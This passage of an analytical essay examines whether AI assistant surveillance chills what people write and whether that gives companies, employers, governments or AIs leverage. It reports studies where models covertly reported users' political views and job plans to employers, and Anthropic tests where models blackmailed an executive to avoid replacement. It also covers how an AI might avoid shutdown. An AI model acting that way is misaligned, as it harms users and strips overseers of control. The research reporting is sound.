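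The share of conversations about abortion could also mislead. People who started using ChatGPT in 2026 may want it mainly for work or school, which would lower the share even if nobody was afraid. A researcher would have to follow the same people over time, or at least compare people who joined at about the same date.

### Measuring a chill on chats

The digital rights group EFF predicts that people "would be chilled" in their use of AI without privacy protections. To test this, researchers would need to compare what people typed before and after they learned who might read it. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), as summarised by Tran and colleagues, made a related comparison using 2.5 million posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that users became more aware of privacy after security incidents and after the launch of features that seemed to threaten it. But forum posts about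 ChatGPT are a poor guide to what people ask it in private.

An interrupted time series like Penney's could use daily counts of conversations by subject from an operator's own records. August 2025 would be a bad starting point. That month OpenAI published its statement about the police, but it also made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT, and researchers found that Google was indexing conversations that users had inadvertently made public. American schools were also reopening, which changes what people ask about. October 2026 has a similar problem. On the 30th, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, so people might stop asking because the answers had become less useful.

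The Florida arrest is more promising because a local television station reported it on 30 September, several days before some of the technology press. During those days, users near the sheriff's office were more likely to have heard of it than users elsewhere. The comparison would need to cover lawful topics related to the threat, such as crime fiction or complaints about the police, and unrelated topics such as cooking. There might be too few local users to detect anything but a large effect.

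An operator could get a clearer answer by experiment. Christakis recommends that every service tell users on the screen that people may review their chats. An operator could show this notice to a random half of its users first and compare what the two halves ask. It could also show different groups different true statements: that software scans chats, that staff may read them, or that the company may tell the police about threats. This would separate the effect of a human reader from that of a possible penalty, which none of the surveys does.

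If the notice reduces the share of conversations about a sensitive subject from 1% to 0.95%, the experiment would need about 600,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, even if every conversation comes from a different person. An operator with a billion users could easily collect that many, but most outside researchers could not.

Researchers would also have to measure how much personal detail people give, as well as the number of sensitive chats, because the man with headaches might go on asking but leave out his wife and his money. To learn whether users switched to a temporary chat or another service, they would need volunteers who share their browsing records. The study should continue for months, because people startled by a notice in the first week may click past it by the tenth.

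## Whether belief in an all-seeing assistant would confer leverage

Even a large chilling effect on what people tell AI assistants would not mean that anyone gained from it. One theory of what a watcher gains comes from a 2019 article by Farrell and Newman, who argue that the networks carrying the world's money and information have become centralised, so that most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out of the network (the "chokepoint effect").

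Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury compelled SWIFT to hand over records and searched them to trace terrorists' money, which illustrates the panopticon effect. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, an example of the chokepoint effect.

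Farrell and Newman take from Bentham only the idea of a building from which a few people can easily observe many. They list deterring unwanted actions among the things a state can do with a hub, but they do not claim that observation alone deters anyone, or that people discipline themselves because a state can see their payments.

The SWIFT searches could hardly have disciplined anyone at first, because the Treasury kept them secret until newspapers reported them in 2006. Secrecy made the information better, since people who didn't know the Treasury was reading their transfers kept making them. A watcher who wants obedience, however, has to let people know that it is watching.

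### Compliance before any order

Power over a hub can also make people obey before they are punished. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened to punish foreign firms that kept dealing with Iran. Farrell and Newman report that SWIFT responded by dropping key Iranian institutions, against the wishes of the European Union, while saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

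Banks also turn away customers whom no sanction covers, a practice the industry calls de-risking. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion for letting through drug money and payments that broke sanctions. The next year Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the main company through which Somalis abroad sent money home, although nobody had shown that the company had broken the law. Barclays cited the risk of financial crime in general, so American penalties were probably only part of the reason.

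Closing an account makes sense even if the risk is tiny. Suppose a charity that works in Syria brings a bank $20,000 a year, and the bank sees a 1 in 20,000 chance that one of the charity's payments will lead to a $1 billion penalty. The expected loss is $50,000, so the bank closes the account. It would keep the account if it thought the chance was below 1 in 50,000. But a few large fines are enough to keep a compliance officer's estimate high. In 2014, for example, BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions.

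Washington gains leverage when fear makes a bank refuse an Iranian arms dealer, but it gains nothing from the chilling effect when the same fear makes the bank cut off a family in Mogadishu. A watcher whose aims change may also find it much harder to bring people back than it was to frighten them away. In 2016, after the nuclear agreement had lifted many sanctions, Secretary of State John Kerry assured European bankers that they could do lawful business with Iran, but most large banks still stayed away.

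American law firms provide a more recent case, with a clearer benefit to the government. *The Censorship Machine* (Curlee, 2026), by a former CIA analyst whom the White House had dismissed, reports that after President Trump issued executive orders against particular firms, nine firms pledged a combined $940 million in free legal work for causes he supports. Eight of the nine had never been named in an order. The government did not need to surveil them, because they knew what the president wanted and had seen him punish others. In July the Justice Department subpoenaed the firms' communications about the deals anyway.

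### The argument about AI

An assistant that reads everything its users write could, in principle, put whoever controls it in a similar position. The argument has five premises:

1. Many people use the assistant for matters that the watcher cares about.
2. They believe that the assistant observes everything and that the watcher can find out what it has observed.
3. They expect to suffer if the watcher finds out about something it dislikes.
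4. They therefore avoid acts that the watcher dislikes.
5. Their avoidance serves the watcher's aims.

If all five premises are true, the watcher gains from people's fear without having to punish or threaten anyone at the time. Wide use is the easiest to accept. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Estonia gives high-school students free access to an AI assistant and that Malta plans to give every citizen an account. Surveys suggest that belief in total observation is much less common, since most users did not know that courts or the police could demand their chats.

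Belief in total observation reduces the penalty a watcher needs to deter people. By the earlier arithmetic, a prisoner who thinks detection is unlikely obeys only if the penalty is many times what he gains, but if he is certain of detection, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. A watcher whom people believed to see everything would therefore not need prisons, and a poor performance review or a missed promotion might be enough if people expected it to follow.

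The premise about avoidance holds only if people know or can guess what the watcher dislikes. Leverage also requires that people's conduct would follow the watcher's aims if those aims changed, so a watcher that merely benefits by luck does not have it. The argument therefore depends on whether users know what the watcher wants and fear what it can do, and the answers differ for a company, a government and an AI system with its own aims.

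### Companies and employers

A company that sells an assistant to the public mostly wants people to use it and pay for it. The company can close users' accounts and report them to the police, but they have little reason to think it would punish them for a lawful opinion. Avoidance would usually hurt the company, which would collect less data and might lose subscribers. It may benefit a little if people stop writing violent scenes that its reviewers must read. In this case, the company has influence over its users but hardly any leverage.

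An employer that runs the assistant its staff use is also an operator, and it has much more to gain. Employees generally know that it wants them to work hard, not to look for another job and perhaps not to join a union, and that it can dismiss them. Jeong and colleagues consider an organisation that installs an assistant on its staff's computers, with access to their files and messages. Staff cannot remove it or read its instructions. They may be able to pause it, but the organisation can see when they do and may treat it as evasion. Staff therefore lack the easy way of avoiding surveillance that often limits a watcher's influence.

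To find out how readily assistants would report people, the researchers wrote 330 fictional cases set in companies, schools and police forces. Each case contained a list of contacts and ten documents, half routine and half with evidence of something reportable. The evidence ranged from home batteries that had caught fire to an employee's political beliefs or plans to change jobs. Six of the ten models reported to somebody without being instructed to, and several did so in at least 3% to 30% of cases. After the researchers edited the instructions a few times, almost all the models reported in more than 75% of cases.

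These rates don't measure the risk on an ordinary working day, because every case contained something to report. Jeong and colleagues also found no known real-world example of such surveillance. An employer might not control the results, either. When Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from its instructions that an organisation was spying on its staff, it reported the spying, and in several cases emailed outside regulators.

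In a demonstration, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Cowork hidden instructions from a doctoral student's supervisor. When the student asked for a summary of things to do, the assistant searched the files, found a job offer from a start-up and reported it to the supervisor as a matter of "career growth opportunities". The supervisor gained information, and perhaps a chance to act on it, without changing the student's conduct. If the student had known about the instructions, they would probably have kept the offer on another computer, and the supervisor would not have learned of it.

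The employer therefore has to choose between hidden monitoring, which reveals who is planning to leave, and announced monitoring, which may discourage people from job hunting at work but also leads them to hide it. Only announced monitoring fits the argument, and it benefits the employer only if people give up the search instead of continuing it on their phones.

### A government that can read the records

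A government can punish people more severely than a company can, and it can make its wishes known. Evidence from repressive states suggests that fear depends heavily on penalties that people have seen. The closest real case involving an assistant or other AI tool comes from American government offices in spring 2025, when staff came to believe that software was reading their messages for signs of disloyalty.

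According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor communications, including those on Microsoft Teams. A source said the team was looking for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used AI in this way. The EPA later said that it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team, but did not directly say whether it was using AI to monitor its workers.

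Staff behaved as though the reports were true. Berg and Gedeon reported in the Guardian article *Federal Workers Fear Musk’s ‘Efficiency’ Agency Is Using AI to Spy* that supervisors at the State Department advised people to act as if a microphone were always on. Some staff bought white noise machines, and others ran the tap in the break room to cover their conversations. The White House called the story untrue.

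Most of the argument's premises held at the EPA. Staff could not avoid the agency's own phones and software, many believed somebody was watching, and they knew which opinions to avoid. They also had reason to expect a penalty, because the agency had put nearly 600 people on leave since January. The monitoring software may not have existed, but a frightened employee would act the same either way. If the appointees spread the story to keep people quiet, they had found an easy way to do it, and they could have named different opinions to avoid the following month.

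It is unknown how much criticism the agencies lost. Berg and Gedeon spoke to more than two dozen employees, and *The House of DOGE*, a newsletter from Crooked Media, the Guardian's partner in the investigation, says that many of them had answered its requests for sources. People who write to a critical newsletter about surveillance are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, but also more willing to speak. AI was also not the only cause of fear in these offices. Thousands of federal workers had just lost their jobs, and many would have watched their words even without monitoring.

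### An AI system with aims of its own

Leverage would be harder for an AI system to gain for itself. People cannot adjust their conduct to aims they do not know about, and an AI system whose aims conflicted with theirs would have reason to hide them. It would also need some way to hurt people, and they would have to believe it might do so. No survey has asked office workers whether they hold back criticism because of what an assistant might want.

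Staying in use is one aim that would be easy to guess. A system with that aim would only need officials to stop proposing to replace it. Anthropic tested whether models would resist replacement when given the means to hurt the person responsible for it.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 tests in which a model played "Alex", an assistant that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then found emails showing that the company was changing direction and that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Other emails revealed that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only option. Colleagues had already failed to change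 Johnson's mind, and the chief executive was out of reach.

Anthropic tested 16 models, with 100 runs each. It also ran a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. The table shows how often some of the models tried blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
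| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model tried blackmail when Anthropic removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when it had no assigned goal, but other models still tried blackmail often. Instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar rules, reduced its rate from 96% to 37%.

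The rates are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in a real office, because Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make its own models misbehave. Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests. But the models may not have treated the story as fiction. In another 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model's statements about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

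Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes 48 runs of a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario from the same research. In the espionage runs, the models refused to leak documents. In the blackmail runs, they either refused or ran out of space while refusing.

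A misbehaviour rate of zero on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks. In the longer version of Anthropic's post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly zero after training on similar scenarios, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They found that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their ethical dilemmas improved behaviour more broadly. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action by itself, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public scenarios.

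### Threats and silence

Blackmail requires the watcher to act, whereas a chilling effect requires no action from the watcher. The model's message to Johnson contained a demand, a threat and a deadline. It gave him the knowledge and fear that people must already have for a chilling effect to occur. The message also left evidence, which a chilling effect does not, because nobody has asked for anything.

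The two also need opposite behaviour from the person being watched. A chill on private correspondence protects people from blackmail. The model could threaten Johnson only because his affair had come up in his work email. In one of the fictional emails, he angrily tells the other woman never to write to him there. If she had feared that an assistant was reading the company's mail, she would have used another channel, and the model would have had nothing to threaten him with.

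A known threat could still cause a chill later. If an assistant had really blackmailed an executive and the news had spread, other executives, like the banks that read about HSBC, might hesitate to suggest replacing their own assistants, even if those assistants had never threatened them. The tests became widely known, but they involved no real victim, and the developer responded by changing how it trained its models. An executive who read the whole story would have more reason to worry about old models than to keep an assistant the company no longer wanted.

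### What fear costs the watcher

People who are afraid hide their opinions, so the watcher learns less. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Ronald Wintrobe, also an economist, called the resulting problem for a ruler the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear him, the less he can tell whether they support him. Curlee makes a similar point about the American government, which still needs the experts it has frightened but no longer hears from them.

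An assistant might reduce the problem if it could detect the pretence. Jeong and colleagues discuss reports based on a system's inferences about what someone may do, which could draw on drafts, files and working habits as well as stated opinions. People would then have to keep their views off the machine altogether. Some would manage it, and the assistant would make mistakes about the others that they had no chance to correct.

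Kuran's idea also explains why a ruler can benefit for a time from not knowing what people think. People who hide their discontent from him also hide it from each other, so each thinks that few would join a protest. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. A watcher who mainly wants to prevent organised opposition may accept bad information, although this also leaves the watcher without warning when people are about to speak out.

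People can also move to other tools. Berg and Gedeon report that at the US Agency for International Development, the acting administrator suddenly appeared in a group chat of more than 40 contractors. A former employee said that everyone then went to Signal or WhatsApp, so by revealing that he was watching, the administrator lost access to their conversations.

A tool is harder to leave when it has no good replacement. Farrell and Newman argue that users stay with a hub as long as leaving would be worse for them, and that one person gains little by leaving a network such as Facebook unless friends leave too. An AI assistant should be easier to leave, because someone can ask a different model for help without persuading anybody else to switch. At work, though, the employer usually chooses the assistant. A complaint that moves from an official channel to Signal may also no longer reach anyone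 who can act on it.

Open fear may also lead the public to demand limits on the watcher. Soon after the reports about federal workers, the privacy group EPIC (2025) opened an investigation, though it cannot order an agency to stop. According to Farrell and Newman, the Snowden disclosures led to reforms that partly limited the American government's access to its citizens' data. But exposure did not end the Treasury's use of SWIFT. European politicians protested at first, then quietly accepted it because the United States shared what it found.

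An AI system acting for itself would be more vulnerable to this reaction than a government, because the people it frightened could turn it off. It might avoid being turned off if the only people able to do it were those with the most to hide. A company can protect itself by giving several people the authority to turn the system off, including at least one whose private correspondence the assistant cannot read.

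### Whether a watcher can aim a chill

A general chill silences remarks that would have helped the watcher as well as remarks that would have hurt it. Suppose fear stops 42 complaints from reaching a minister. Twelve would have embarrassed the minister, who gains 5 from not receiving each one. The other 30 concerned fraud by contractors, and the minister loses 3 by not hearing each one. The minister gains 60 and loses 90, and so would be better off if nobody were afraid. If all 42 complaints had been embarrassing, the minister would have gained 210.

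Vague threats make this worse. Curlee describes a September 2025 presidential memorandum that directed the tax authorities to make sure tax-exempt groups were not financing political violence, and listed "anti-Americanism" among the motives to look for. No group has lost its exemption, but Curlee says the threat has chilled the whole sector. The evidence is mixed, because some of it is layoffs and deficits at research institutes, which could have other causes.

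A watcher can influence behavior more precisely by saying what it wants. EPA staff heard that the software was searching for hostility to two named men, and the law firms could see which causes would please the president. But clear demands are easier to quote in a newspaper or a lawsuit than vague ones. They also require the watcher to act, which makes its power less like the silent kind described in the argument and more like an ordinary threat.

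### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government department has 1,000 officials, each with one criticism to make of a policy. Of these, 600 believe that the department's AI assistant reports them to the minister. Because of that belief, 60 of the 600 leave the criticism out of what they write with the assistant. Of those 60, 18 make the criticism elsewhere, for example over lunch with a senior colleague, and 42 don't make it at all. The other 940 officials write what they would have written anyway.

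The number of officials who stay silent equals the total number of officials multiplied by three shares: the share who believe the assistant is all-seeing, the share of those believers who drop the criticism, and the share of those who drop it and do not voice it elsewhere.

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 42

The table changes one share at a time.

| Change | Believe | Drop it | Voice it elsewhere | Stay silent |
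| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600 | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 90% believe | 900 | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| 3.3% of believers drop it | 600 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Half of believers drop it | 600 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 90% of those who drop it voice it elsewhere | 600 | 60 | 54 | 6 |

The share of believers who drop their criticism matters but is hard to estimate. The 3.3% figure is the extra share of questions that people in Kazakhstan refused to answer after a reminder of surveillance. Officials who have seen colleagues dismissed might react far more strongly. Some fear of speaking up is realistic. In Washington Technology's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores ‘layer cake of trauma’* (2026), only 22.5% of American federal workers felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. But that question did not mention AI, so its result cannot replace the invented 600.

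If the minister wants a general idea of what officials think, missing 42 of the 1,000 criticisms hardly matters. The minister still hears the other 958, 940 of them through the assistant, and would probably draw the same conclusions from all 1,000.

The 42 officials would matter in a close vote. Suppose the department asks its officials whether to keep the assistant for another five years, and 520 are against and 480 in favour. If the 42 are all opponents who decide not to vote, the assistant stays by 480 votes to 478. A ballot kept secret from the assistant would prevent this, provided officials believed it was secret.

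Silence also matters when few people know something. Suppose three officials have noticed that the assistant leaves certain complaints out of its summaries, and one report would get this fixed. If each has the department's average 4.2% chance of staying silent, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is about 1 in 13,500. But the people who know about a fault in the assistant may be the ones who expect it to report them. If each instead has a 90% chance of staying silent, the fault goes unreported about 73% of the time, and the department's average would still look normal.

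One person's silence can keep others silent if they are waiting for someone else to complain first. In a group of 100 officials, one might complain without encouragement, the next only after seeing one complaint, the next after seeing two, and so on. If fear of the assistant silences the first official, the other 99 stay silent too, even if none of them fears it. Kuran describes the same process in reverse in the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, when a few early protesters made it safer for others to follow.

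Neither the minister nor the assistant has necessarily gained leverage in any of these cases. A researcher could test for leverage by changing what officials believe the watcher wants. Suppose officials thought the minister wanted to keep the assistant, then learned that the minister wanted to get rid of it. If the assistant's supporters then went quiet and its opponents spoke up, the minister would have leverage over the vote. If the same 42 opponents still stayed silent, their fear would have helped the minister before the change but hindered the minister after it.
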